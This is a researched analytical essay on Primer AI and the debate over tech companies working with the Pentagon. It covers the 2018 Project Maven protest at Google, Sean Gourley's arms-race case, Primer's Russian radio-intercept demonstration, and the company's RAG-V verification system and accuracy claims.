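# Primer AI and the debate over technology companies working with the Pentagon

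## The 2018 Project Maven protest and the companies that chose defense work

Primer AI, formally Primer Technologies, is a San Francisco company whose software reads and summarises large volumes of text, mainly for military and intelligence analysts. Sean Gourley, a physicist from New Zealand, founded it in 2015. Its leaders believe technology companies should work for the Pentagon, as do the leaders of Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, which are much larger. Many engineers in the industry disagree. The debate took its present form in the spring of 2018, when thousands of Google employees demanded that the company stop working on Project Maven, a military programme.

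### Project Maven and Google's part in it

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. In Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018), Work recalls that three seven-person teams, working constantly, could look through about 15 percent of the footage. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), set the first task as providing computer vision software to detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State and alert analysts. Once this worked, the team was to apply similar technology to other areas of defense intelligence.

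Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that the software would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

Three terms are central to the dispute. An analyst tool is software that searches, translates, summarises or organises information for a person to judge. A human in the loop means that a person must review or approve what a system produces before it takes effect. Targeting is the series of steps from collecting information to choosing, approving and striking a target. Maven was an analyst tool with a human in the loop, and it was used in the first steps of targeting.

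Maven's software also made important errors, one of which Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, later described to a Stanford class. As Blank, one of the course's teachers, paraphrased him, the developers had not trained the software on images of women in full-length black burkas, and it could not recognize them in Afghanistan.

Google won its Maven contract in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The reporter Kate Conger explained on PBS that the work was image classification, which meant labeling objects in footage as cars, buildings or people. Executives told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Internal emails suggested it was worth about $15 million, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018), and showed that Google saw the deal as a way to win more military and intelligence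 contracts. The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Staff therefore had reason to think that executives were playing down Google's plans for military work.

### The protest and Google's decision

Word of the contract spread inside Google in late February 2018 and reached the press in March. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported that a protest letter had more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April, including dozens from senior engineers. It had nearly 4,000 in May and more than 4,000 by late June, when Bloomberg published *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*. Google then had about 70,000 employees, so roughly one in seventeen signed. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics supported the protest in a separate letter.

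The signatories demanded that Google cancel the project, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces these demands. The signatories argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder to hire. They also made a moral argument that Google could not hand responsibility for its technology to a third party, even the US government.

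Some of the employees who resigned also told Gizmodo (2018) that humans, not algorithms, should be responsible for work that might end in a death. Others thought Google should do no military work, or complained that executives had become less open with staff. Google replied that the software served "to flag images for human review" and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. This reply partly addresses the concern about algorithms making lethal judgements, but not the objection of employees who do not want to contribute to a strike at all.

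On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Project Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Google published AI principles that listed seven objectives and four kinds of application it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

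This was less than the signatories had asked for, because "warfare technology" is a far wider category than weapons. It includes much military software that is not a weapon, such as most analyst tools. Google did not settle whether a program that labels vehicles in drone footage would "directly facilitate" injury. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) ruled out follow-on Maven contracts but did not call the existing one a breach of the new rules, describing it as limited work in which "saving lives was the overarching intent".

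Google's break with Project Maven was not quite complete either. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a Google vice president told staff that another, unnamed company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google dropped the weapons pledge from its public principles in February 2025 and has since agreed to classified military work.

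### Robert Work's reply

Work had left the Pentagon by the time Google withdrew, and he answered the protesters at a conference in Washington on 26 June 2018. His reply was stronger than Google's own defence because it conceded the protesters' main factual point. "I fully agree that it might end up with us taking a shot," he said, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). But he argued that the same analysis might save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians from an attack. Refusing to help could therefore have victims too, and Work said that the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves. The term usually describes people who take risks because others will bear the consequences, and Work seems to have meant something similar, that engineers in California were avoiding guilt for themselves while soldiers and civilians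 elsewhere bore the risk.

Work added that the Pentagon had picked video analysis for Maven because it looked like the least objectionable thing to ask of a company such as Google. He also noted that Google had recently opened an AI research centre in Beijing. China's policy of "civil-military fusion" ties companies and universities to the armed forces, and Work argued that anything done in the centre would reach the Chinese military.

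Other speakers at the conference questioned the first argument. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, objected that counting lives saved hides the second-, third- and fourth-order effects of a technology, and that helping the US defense industry might also help other countries. Christina Monaco of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the government, doubted that anyone could count the lives saved by avoiding an action. These objections seem right, since Work's 500 lives were hypothetical and an argument from possible lives saved would justify almost any military contract. But they don't answer the main point of the reply, which is that the protesters considered the harm Maven might do and said little in their letter about the harm it might prevent.

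The China argument is weaker because it is only a charge of inconsistency, which Google could have answered as easily by closing the Beijing centre as by renewing Maven. Google's staff also spoke out about China. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned in 2018 over the company's search-engine work there.

Work also had interests in the matter. He had founded Maven, advised the data company Govini, and was a principal at the consultancy WestExec Advisors. The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon* describes how WestExec helps technology firms sell to the government. These interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

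### The companies that never stopped

Work hoped that Google's withdrawal was not "a canary in the coal mine". Two years later Poulson, by then running the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, examined four and a half years of public federal contracting data to see whether the industry had turned away from the military. Poulson (2020), in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, found that among a long list of well-known technology companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter appeared to avoid major military and law-enforcement contracts. Palantir and Anduril, the firms most often linked with defense, were modest suppliers compared with IBM, Microsoft, Dell, Amazon and Hewlett Packard.

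The data are messy. For example, the record of one large cloud-computing award to Microsoft lists a guaranteed value of zero and a potential value of $10 billion. Poulson therefore ranked companies within each agency by three measures of contract value and kept each company's best ranking. This tends to overstate every company's rank, but it overstates Palantir's as much as IBM's, so it probably doesn't change the order.

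Much of the business is also hard to see because it runs through intermediaries, as Google's Maven contract did. Poulson told Marketplace (2020) that Microsoft alone had more than 5,000 subcontracts with firms that work for federal agencies. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, later used Tech Inquiry's figures to put awards from 2018 to 2022 at $13.5 billion for Microsoft, $10.2 billion for Amazon and $4.3 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's sales staff handed out pitch sheets at a special-operations trade fair in May 2018, during the protest.

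Eric Gillespie, Govini's founder, gave a very different figure at the time, saying that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the Defense Department. Both claims could be true, since a company can sell the Pentagon servers and office software for decades without assigning any machine-learning engineers to its projects. According to Gillespie, though, the obstacle was mostly commercial, because venture investors regarded government customers as "the kiss of death" and most companies found the market too small to justify the paperwork.

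Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and, later, the AI developer Anthropic all worked on Maven after Google left, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), and it is now a permanent military programme. The protest changed what Google did for some years but did not deprive the Pentagon of the technology. It also left an opening for companies willing to say openly that they wanted this work.

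### Primer's beginnings

Gourley wrote his doctorate at Oxford on mathematical patterns in insurgencies, then started his first company, Quid, which made data visualisations, according to Founders Network's *How Sean Gourley, Primer Founder and CEO, Pivoted from ‘Mathematics of War’*. He founded Primer in 2015 and kept it out of the press for more than two years.

When Primer appeared publicly in October 2017, it looked only partly like a defense company. In *AI Startup Raises Millions to Digest Intel for Spies, Financiers and Walmart*, Hackett (2017) describes Gourley demonstrating the product on a long list of Bitcoin headlines. The software condensed them into a single page resembling an encyclopedia entry, with charts, maps, a timeline and links to the sources. It could read English, Russian and Chinese. Customers included Walmart, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and some US spy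 agencies. Gourley claimed not to know which agencies, because In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence community, managed those relationships. Primer's stated ambition was to sell to small and midsize businesses that could not afford intelligence departments.

Primer set out to solve the same problem as Maven, but for documents instead of video. In a post by the investment firm DCVC, Gourley cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency estimate that the agency would need eight million analysts to look at everything it had collected.

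Primer announced $14.7 million in funding at its debut, from investors including In-Q-Tel. It announced another $40 million in November 2018, which FinSMEs reported would pay for new languages, new markets and a larger presence in Washington and New York. The company began working with the Air Force and Army in 2020, according to Primer (2023), which also announced a $69 million round and a new chief executive, Sean Moriarty. Primer had raised $110 million between the $40 million and $69 million rounds, and the funding tracker Employbl puts its total funding at about $237 million.

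Primer's current size is harder to establish. Hackett counted three dozen employees in 2017, most of them engineers. The company's website lists executives, investors and a federal advisory board of retired generals and former CIA officials, but no headcount. The 2023 funding announcement does not include revenue.

### Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI

The companies usually grouped with Primer sell quite different things. In the table below, the Palantir figure comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Anduril and Scale AI figures are well out of date. They come from *Silicon Valley & Defense Tech*, which the investor Elad Gil wrote around the time of Palantir's stock-market listing in 2020. The figures in the table measure different things and give only a rough sense of scale.

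| Company | What it sells | An indication of size | How close it comes to weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Autonomous weapons systems | One five-year Homeland Security contract of $250 million, about 2020 | Makes them |
| Palantir | Software that combines and analyses government data, including the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven | At least $1.4 billion from the Defense Department since 2008 | Helps commanders to follow a battle and recognise targets |
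| Scale AI | Labelled data for training machine-learning systems | One Army contract of $91 million, about 2020 | Supplies material from which others build military AI |
| Primer | Software that searches and summarises text | About $237 million raised from investors since 2015 | Produces text for an analyst to read |

Primer is the smallest of the four companies. It has raised less in total than the value of that single Anduril contract, and Scale AI's Army contract was worth more than the roughly $58 million Primer had raised before its $110 million round. The trade publication SWFI, which names Palantir as a Primer competitor, reported that Morgan Stanley's funds valued Palantir at about $4.4 billion in September 2018, weeks before Primer raised its $40 million.

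Primer's work is also the furthest from weapons, since its software mainly processes language and produces text for people to read. But analysts' reports inform decisions about whom to watch and sometimes whom to strike, so a faulty summary can lead to harm. Protesters objected to Maven even though its labels on drone footage were also only information for analysts.

Primer's position on the protest in 2018 is unclear. No company statement about Maven has surfaced from that year, and Primer's public position is documented mainly from later years. In October 2022, Gourley told Physics Today (2022) that the United States was in "an arms race with artificial intelligence" and that its military advantage was at stake.

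## Primer's case for serving the military, 2018 to 2023

Gourley had set out the argument behind his "arms race" remark earlier that summer. On 21 July 2022 he addressed a commission on AI run by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and Primer published his notes as *AI in Warfare* (2022). He made the same case the following week on the podcast Tech'ed Up, in an episode titled *China Could Win a War in 72 Hours*. The host, Niki Christoff, used to work at Google, calls herself a hawk and agreed with nearly everything he said.

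Gourley argues that AI gives whoever has it a decisive lead in war, as nuclear weapons and then precision weapons did, and that a country without it could lose a war in 72 hours. He says China is determined to win the race for AI, and that its technology companies already work closely with its armed forces. He concludes that American companies have a duty to take part, and that a company that sells to China cannot defend refusing to sell to the Pentagon.

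### The 72-hour war

Military planners use "offset" to mean a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's larger forces. Gourley, who calls AI the "third offset", defines the term much more strongly, as an advantage so large that the side without it is "effectively defeated before a conflict even starts". He bases this on the two earlier offsets. He says that nuclear weapons ended the Second World War, and that stealth aircraft and precision munitions allowed the United States to defeat Iraq's army in less than 72 hours in 1991.

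The claim about Iraq is wrong. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Gulf War 1990-1991*, the bombardment began on 17 January 1991 and lasted five weeks. The ground assault started on 24 February, and the coalition declared a ceasefire 100 hours later. So the ground campaign alone took more than four days, and all the fighting took six weeks. American and allied forces had also spent five months sailing to the Gulf, as the Hoover Institution recounts, and many of Iraq's ground forces survived the bombing.

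It was still a very one-sided war, and Gourley could correct its length and keep his general point that better technology can produce a lopsided victory. But his argument that engineers must start work in peacetime depends on wars being short, because a country that has fallen behind has no time to catch up in three days. If wars last for months or years, companies that stayed out can join once the threat is clear.

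Gourley's own research is awkward for this argument. The United States still had its precision weapons when it invaded Iraq in 2003, and then faced a long insurgency. Gourley studied that insurgency at Oxford and told Physics Today that the work had shown why insurgencies are so effective. He briefed officers at West Point in 2005 and 2006 before they left for Iraq. Nuclear weapons did not bring the United States quick victories in Korea or Vietnam either. A large technological lead can let a country destroy an army quickly, but it seems much less reliable for ending a war.

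Gourley also cited Ukraine as proof that AI was already changing warfare. Will Knight, who covers AI for WIRED, said in WNYC's *The Role of AI in the Russia-Ukraine War* that he thought the technology was helping Ukraine more than Russia. Yet the war was almost five months old when Gourley testified. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia has since rebuilt parts of its command systems under wartime pressure. An army can therefore adopt new software in the middle of a war.

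Gourley seems to have expected this. He told WIRED that the algorithm an army takes into a war will not be the one it ends up with. Primer's *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter*, a summary of the WIRED article, repeats the remark. This is sensible advice for a long war, but an army would have little time to follow it in a three-day war. Stanford's *Signals of War*, a summary of an undated talk Gourley gave there, is also more modest than the testimony. It describes AI as already helping intelligence analysts work faster, with broader military uses "still in the early stages".

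### The race with China

Gourley divided the race with China into four parts and judged that each country led in two. He thought the United States was ahead in algorithms, although he thought China's share of important research papers had risen from 2 or 3 percent to nearly 20 percent in six years. He also thought the United States was ahead in computing power, because China could make fewer than one in 20 of the most advanced AI chips it needed. He warned that an invasion of Taiwan, where the largest maker of such chips is based, could change the balance.

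He thought China led in putting AI into use and in labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked up to train a model. His case for the lead in labelled data is thin. He relied on the size of the "50 cent army", the nickname for people whom the Chinese state pays to post comments online. But he also said that labelling military images takes subject-matter experts, and having many paid commenters doesn't give China many people who can tell a tank from a missile launcher.

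As for putting AI into use, Gourley told the Chamber that members of the Communist Party sit on the boards of all China's defense technology companies. In the podcast he said this of every major technology company in the country. He gave no source for either claim. A party member on the board may well make it hard for a company to refuse military work, but it doesn't show that the software is good or that soldiers have it. He also described odd paint schemes on Chinese vehicles and said the only possible conclusion was that China wanted to fool computer vision. That is a reasonable guess, but armies painted vehicles to fool human eyes long before computer vision existed.

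The broad claim that China is investing in military AI is plausible even without Gourley's evidence, and other executives were making it too. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House panel he was worried about Chinese work on swarms of autonomous drones. Gourley's evidence doesn't support the much more specific claim that the race has a finish line and that the side that crosses it first will win any war.

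### Whether companies have a duty to help

Gourley complained to Tech'ed Up that much of Silicon Valley refused to face the issue, hoping somebody else would handle defense while it kept selling ads. He said technology companies had to understand that it was "their duty to participate". His argument has some merit, because people who rely on an army for protection but refuse on principle to help it should explain who should do the work instead.

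But a duty to help defend a country does not imply a duty to accept every contract. A doctor who treats wounded soldiers contributes to defense without agreeing to design missiles. The duty might also belong to the industry as a whole, in which case large companies were already meeting it. Christoff named Amazon and Microsoft as firms that worked well with the government, and the contracting data that Poulson examined in 2020 also suggest that large companies were doing this work. Even Google kept some military work after the 2018 protest. Gourley's argument is strongest against a company that refuses all government work, and few large companies did.

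He did not offer a way to tell an acceptable contract from an unacceptable one. When asked whether Primer could work for other countries, he said that it was happy to have customers on the American side, and he described offices or operations in Britain, Australia and Singapore. This standard depends on who the customer is, while the Google protesters wanted one based on what the software would be used for. The two can lead to different conclusions, since a friendly government can also bomb a house by mistake.

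Gourley's point about selling to China is a charge of inconsistency, like the one Robert Work made against Google. Gourley said "you can't fault a company" for having customers in China, but that such a company could not then refuse to sell defense technology to its own government. The two sales, however, are usually of different things. A company that sells phones in both countries and weapons in neither is treating them alike. The charge would be fair against a company that built surveillance or military systems for Beijing and refused similar work for Washington. Gourley did not name one, and he conceded that selling to the Pentagon might make it harder to keep customers in China.

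Perhaps the best reply to Gourley draws on his own values. He said that Americans would lose their freedom of belief and discussion in a world that China dominated, and that Chinese companies do not question an order to go into defense. An American engineer's freedom to question such an order is therefore part of what he wants to defend. He could answer that people may be free to refuse and still be wrong to do so, and he did talk of persuading engineers rather than compelling them. But to persuade them, he would have to address their reasons. Christoff mentioned the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed and the election of Donald Trump, after which she heard senior executives say that they were uncomfortable selling to the military or the intelligence agencies. These are doubts about what the American government would do with the technology, so pointing to what China might do does not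 resolve them.

Gourley suggested that technology companies' reluctance to work with the military was useful to Beijing. He said that if he were running a Chinese influence campaign, he would keep repeating the idea that technology companies don't do defense. He gave no evidence that such a campaign had changed any American engineer's mind, and the reluctance could be justified even if it benefited China.

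It is also fair to ask who gains from talk of an arms race. Gourley told Physics Today that about 70 percent of Primer's clients in 2022 were in defense and intelligence. The testimony also served as advertising. A page on a trade site, Defense One's *AI In Warfare*, offered it as a download under the same warnings about a "brewing global arms race". Companies in China can presumably point to American spending in the same way, so this talk may help bring about an arms race.

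The remedies in the testimony also matched Primer's interests closely. Gourley complained that a purchase could take three years or more, by which time the software was obsolete and the small company that made it might have gone out of business. Certifying cloud software for federal use could take up to two years and cost $2.25 million on average, plus another $1 million every year. Agencies did not accept each other's security approvals, so a company that had spent about twelve months satisfying the Defense Intelligence Agency had to start again with the CIA. These complaints are specific and probably fair, and someone who runs a small contractor is well placed to make them. Their merit does not depend on the race with China, though the race makes them sound more urgent.

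### The Russian radio demonstration

Primer's main example of what its software could do in a war came in April 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some Russian troops were talking over unencrypted radio, and hobbyists' receivers were relaying the signals publicly on the internet. Primer's *A New Era of Warfare* (2022) explains what the company did with the signals.

Primer's software downloaded the audio and removed static. It discarded clips that contained music or speakers of other languages, transcribed the Russian speech and translated it into English. Human experts checked the output for places where the models had struggled. Primer then ran a set of models over the text. One identified each conversation's topic and another summarised the conversation. Others picked out people, places, mentions of military equipment, and "calls to action", meaning orders, with the time of each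 order.

The company says that one afternoon of this work showed Russian forces under heavy fire, losing tanks and receiving orders to retreat, and that two soldiers were lost. Gourley told Physics Today that analysts would otherwise have to listen to soldiers talking about coffee.

Primer was fairly open about the mistakes. The summariser had trouble with speakers who kept repeating their own names, as people do on military radio. The equipment model, which Primer had trained a year earlier on the fighting in the Donbas, did not recognise "helis" as helicopters. The model that found places missed map coordinates, which artillery units use all the time. Primer said users could correct the output and retrain the models themselves. It did not publish an error rate or say how many hours of audio it had processed, so outsiders can't tell how common these mistakes were.

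Gregory Allen, who had worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon, said on WNYC that the National Security Agency could already do what the demonstration showed, using thousands of trained analysts and translators. AI, he said, was making "a less perfect version of that capability" available to many more people. That is a real achievement, but it also counts against the idea of a third offset, because if a small company can assemble the capability from commercial models and public radio feeds, other countries can too.

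Primer said that one advantage of its feed of orders was that analysts could use it without being specialists in Russian. But an analyst who doesn't know Russian can't check the translation, and so is less likely to catch an error than the experts who reviewed Primer's own test. Errors would matter most if users retrained the software to find coordinates, as Primer suggested, because a list of orders and map references is close to what an artillery commander needs to choose a target.

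It is not clear whether anyone used the tool in the war. Primer's post describes the work as a chance to test its platform and names no army or agency that received the results, but it also describes a system that could monitor Russian radio continuously. Knight said in April that Primer was trying to sell the technology to intelligence agencies, and by October Gourley was talking about deploying such models in Ukraine as though this were routine. A company has good reasons not to name a customer in wartime. But if somebody had acted on a mistranslated order and killed the wrong people, nobody outside would have known that Primer's software was involved, or whom to ask about it.

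### The 2023 letters

In 2023 Primer began to campaign alongside larger defense companies. On 23 June thirteen executives and investors wrote to Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, to endorse an Atlantic Council commission's proposals on how the Pentagon buys technology. Eight were investors, and the other five ran or represented companies. The five included Brian Schimpf, the chief executive of Anduril, Aki Jain, who ran Palantir's US government business, and Mark Brunner, Primer's president for the public sector. Brunner specialized in government relations and political consulting, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Mark Brunner*.

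The signatories wanted more staff for the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and more than $20 billion in additional procurement money. They also suggested a $250 million fund for products that had done well in military exercises, and lighter accounting rules for contractors.

A second letter followed on 24 October, asking the leaders of the congressional spending committees to keep a provision that gave the Defense Innovation Unit over $1 billion. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, organised it, and more than 60 companies and investors signed, including Primer, Palantir and Anduril. Scale AI signed neither letter, so the four companies shared a general outlook more than a formal campaign.

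Hamas attacked Israel seventeen days before the second letter. Moriarty, Primer's new chief executive, said in the company's statement on the letter that the attack made it "brutally clear" that democracies needed tools to warn them of aggression. He said US intelligence agencies were already using such tools with concrete results. He was using the attack to argue for spending that might benefit his company, but he did not describe any of the results or explain how the tools would have given warning of the attack.

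The letters also fit poorly with Gourley's account of the problem. In 2022 he had blamed engineers and executives who would not work on defense. A year later dozens of companies and investors were asking for more defense work, and the June signatories blamed the Pentagon, which they thought was too slow to adopt existing technology. Both obstacles can be real, but if willing companies were going bankrupt while they waited for contracts, as Gourley had told the Chamber, a few more willing companies would not have helped much. Neither letter discusses what the military should use the technology for or what a company might reasonably refuse to build.

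### Retired commanders and a lobbyist

Primer began recruiting former officials well before it made its public case. Walsh (2020) reported in *Thomas, Jamieson Join Primer’s Advisory Board* that Tony Thomas, a retired general who had led US Special Operations Command, and Dash Jamieson, a former head of Air Force intelligence, would advise the company as it expanded its work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Primer's federal advisory board came to include Sue Gordon, formerly the second most senior US intelligence official; Dawn Meyerriecks, who had run science and technology at the CIA; and Stephen Townsend, another retired general. Primer announced that Clay Hutmacher, who had commanded the Army's special operations aviators, joined its board of directors in October 2023.

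A company that builds tools for analysts and soldiers needs advice from people who have used such tools or commanded those who did. The worry is that former commanders' contacts and prestige can also help sell a product whether or not it is good. For example, Primer's *Public Sector Capabilities Statement*, a sales sheet, quotes praise from Thomas and Jamieson and gives their former military posts, but not their positions as advisers to Primer. An official who skimmed the sheet could take the quotes for independent endorsements.

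Gourley told the Chamber that "the deck is stacked for insiders" in military procurement. Hiring insiders is a sensible response for a small company that believes this, but it doesn't make procurement any fairer for a competitor that can't afford to hire a general.

No lobbying registration for Primer from 2018 to 2023 has surfaced, although companies can also press their case through trade groups, as Primer did with the October letter. Invoke LLC's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists Primer as a client of the Baltimore firm from 1 April 2025, and lists the annual defense authorization, defense appropriations and intelligence authorization bills as the subjects. Gourley had praised the House version of the intelligence bill on the podcast in 2022. The firm's lobbyist, Jane Lee, had advised Senator Mitch McConnell and worked for the Senate Appropriations Committee. The tracking site congress.wiki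 puts Primer's reported spending at $240,000 over five filings. One of the five appears to be the registration itself, which would put spending at about $60,000 a quarter.

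## Keeping a person in charge: Primer's analyst tools since 2023

Sean Moriarty replaced Gourley as Primer's chief executive on 19 April 2023. Most of his experience was in consumer businesses, including running Ticketmaster and the media company Leaf Group. Primer's *Introducing our New CEO* (2023) described the company's products as "reliable and trusted AI". Since then Primer has talked less about Gourley's arms race and more about whether analysts can depend on its software. The change was gradual, and a June 2023 headline in Primer's *Newsroom* still mentions "the AI arms race". Moriarty did not doubt that companies should serve the military, as the letters of 2023 show. But language models had just become popular and were already notorious for making things up, so a company selling them to intelligence agencies had to explain why the agencies should believe the output.

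### "Always human"

Primer calls its guiding principle "always human", meaning that its software should help people make decisions, not replace them. One reason, Moriarty said in Primer's *Building trust and utility in AI systems for defense* (December 2023), is that software cannot supply human judgment, because "the human is responsible for the decision that is made".

Leonard Law, the company's chief product officer, applied the principle to weapons in Primer's *Avoiding the AI hype trap* (2024). He wrote that "we are not ready for AI to make decisions reserved for humans", above all the decision to use lethal force. Law said that AI had a long way to go before full autonomy, and that organisations should adopt it at a pace that matches its maturity. His objection therefore depends on the current state of the technology, unlike the objection that it is wrong in principle for a machine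 to decide to kill.

Moriarty's reason is different, because software would not become responsible by becoming more accurate. The two men agree for now, but they might disagree if a future system made fewer mistakes than officers do. Under Law's argument, the system could then decide, unless he meant that some decisions should stay "reserved for humans" forever. No later statement by Law on this point has surfaced.

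Primer's software does not fire weapons, so the more practical question is whether a person checks what it writes. "Always human" is weaker here than a human in the loop because it does not require anyone to approve the output. *One environment for mission analysis*, the current page for Primer's main product, Delta, describes citations and warning flags but no step at which the software holds back a report until a person approves it. Customers can also connect Delta to their own systems, where they decide whether anyone sees the flags.

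Robert Ashley, a Primer adviser and retired general who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, says in Primer's *How AI can keep us from getting into unfair fights* (2025) that the job of intelligence is "informing decisions, not making decisions". But he also recalls, apparently with approval, that his agency had become able to issue an alert, write a report and distribute it "without a human in the loop". He was not talking about Primer's software, but his example shows that a person can make the final decision based on a report that nobody checked.

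### How RAG-V checks an answer

Language models write by predicting plausible words, and they sometimes produce statements their sources do not support, known as hallucinations. John Bohannon, Primer's vice president for data science, asked ChatGPT for a biography of Yurii Shchyhol, then Ukraine's head of cybersecurity. ChatGPT's answer gave Shchyhol's birth year as 1970, but the reference text Bohannon published alongside it gives 1983.

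The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a trusted collection of documents and tells the model to answer only from what it finds. According to Bohannon, in *A foundation for trustworthy AI in Army intelligence and operations*, even the best models made errors 5 to 10 percent of the time with RAG. Primer's answer is RAG-V, where the V stands for verification.

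Bohannon illustrates it with the question of whether British special forces are operating in Ukraine. The software retrieves two news reports, one about leaked American documents and one about a claim by the FSB, Russia's security service. A model drafts a two-sentence answer and cites a report after each sentence. RAG-V then splits the draft into four claims, including that the documents indicate up to 50 British special forces in Ukraine.

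For each claim, the software gives a language model the question, the draft, the claim and the cited source. The model outputs a verdict on whether the source supports the claim, with an explanation. All four checks run at once and take about four seconds. If a claim fails, a model rewrites the faulty sentence and the whole text goes through the checks again. One pass is usually enough, and the most Bohannon had seen was six. The user receives the answer with its citations, and according to Primer (2024), the software also shows the user any error that it cannot correct.

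The check rejects a draft that reverses which country's forces helped the other's. It also rejects a draft that explains what the FSB is, because the explanation comes from the model's training and not from the retrieved reports. This strictness is useful because a model's background knowledge is much less dependable on military jargon than on a famous spy agency.

A language model can help check a language model's answer because comparing one claim with one passage is easier than writing the answer. But if the model misinterprets a piece of jargon when drafting, it may make the same mistake when checking.

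RAG-V also has limits that a better model would not remove. Bohannon says it aims to establish whether the cited sources support a claim, not to find "capital-T Truth". If Primer's software had mistranslated an order in its 2022 test on Russian radio traffic, a summary that repeated the mistranslation would have passed the check. The check also starts from the sentences in the draft, so it does not look for facts that the draft leaves out. If the search misses an important document, the checking model does not receive it either.

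Primer's tools flag contradictions between sources, which helps when a reliable report disputes a false one, but not when ten websites repeat the same false story and no document contradicts them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Aerospace Power*, a podcast episode from the Mitchell Institute, a think tank, the host asked Moriarty about enemies who plant bad information. Moriarty called it a complicated problem and suggested looking at where information comes from, isolating the models from outside interference and comparing public claims with secret intelligence. These precautions are sensible, though isolating a model does nothing about a false document that an analyst has already loaded into it.

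### The accuracy claims

Primer has given slightly different figures for how well RAG-V works. In a sales brochure, *Trusted, reliable AI for U.S. Army’s mission-critical operations*, the company says the system catches "over 99% of errors" before they reach users. Bohannon says it reduces the error rate from roughly 10 percent to 0.1 percent, which would be a 99 percent cut. But in another sales sheet, *RAG-Verification*, the rate with OpenAI's GPT-4o model falls from 9 percent to 0.3 percent, a cut of about 97 percent. Moriarty also told Ceder (2024), in *Primer AI introduces ‘near-zero hallucination’ update to AI platform*, that the final rate was 0.3 percent.

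The figures may come from different models or different versions of the software. It is also unclear what Primer was counting. One error per thousand answers would be very few, but if a typical answer contains 30 claims, one error per thousand claims would put a mistake in about three of every hundred answers.

Even a slightly lower catch rate than 99 percent could leave the analyst with many more errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims and 50 of them are unsupported. A check that catches 99 percent of the 50 misses, on average, one unsupported claim for every 2,000 claims written, while a check that catches 90 percent misses one for every 200, or ten times as many. Neither rate covers false statements that a source supports, or facts that the model left out.

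No outside test of RAG-V is publicly known. Primer built its own test set, with errors its staff wrote by hand, and promised to share more about it. Such a set is useful for comparing versions of the software, but invented errors may be easier to catch than the ones that models make on classified reports.

In an editor's note added to its copy of Ceder's article, Primer says it now emphasises transparency, traceability and reduced risk instead of percentages, and its current product page gives no percentage. This is an improvement, but the company did not say whether the old figures were wrong, and the 2025 post about Ashley still advertised "hallucination-free" software.

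### Whether people catch the remaining errors

Bohannon's paper uses a draft answer to show how RAG-V splits text into claims. In that answer, the FSB alleges that it captured British special forces. According to the source printed beside it, the FSB claimed to have captured a senior figure in the Ukrainian naval special forces. Bohannon does not mention the mistake. It may be deliberate, because in a blog post that shares some of the paper's text, Primer says it planted an inconsistency and challenges readers to find it. The Army paper has no such notice, and an officer could easily read both the answer and the source without noticing the discrepancy.

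Psychologists call the general problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when there is reason to doubt it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their own answer.

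They changed it 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. People with a little familiarity with AI may therefore be at greater risk than those with none, but these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the adviser, not how often it misled them.

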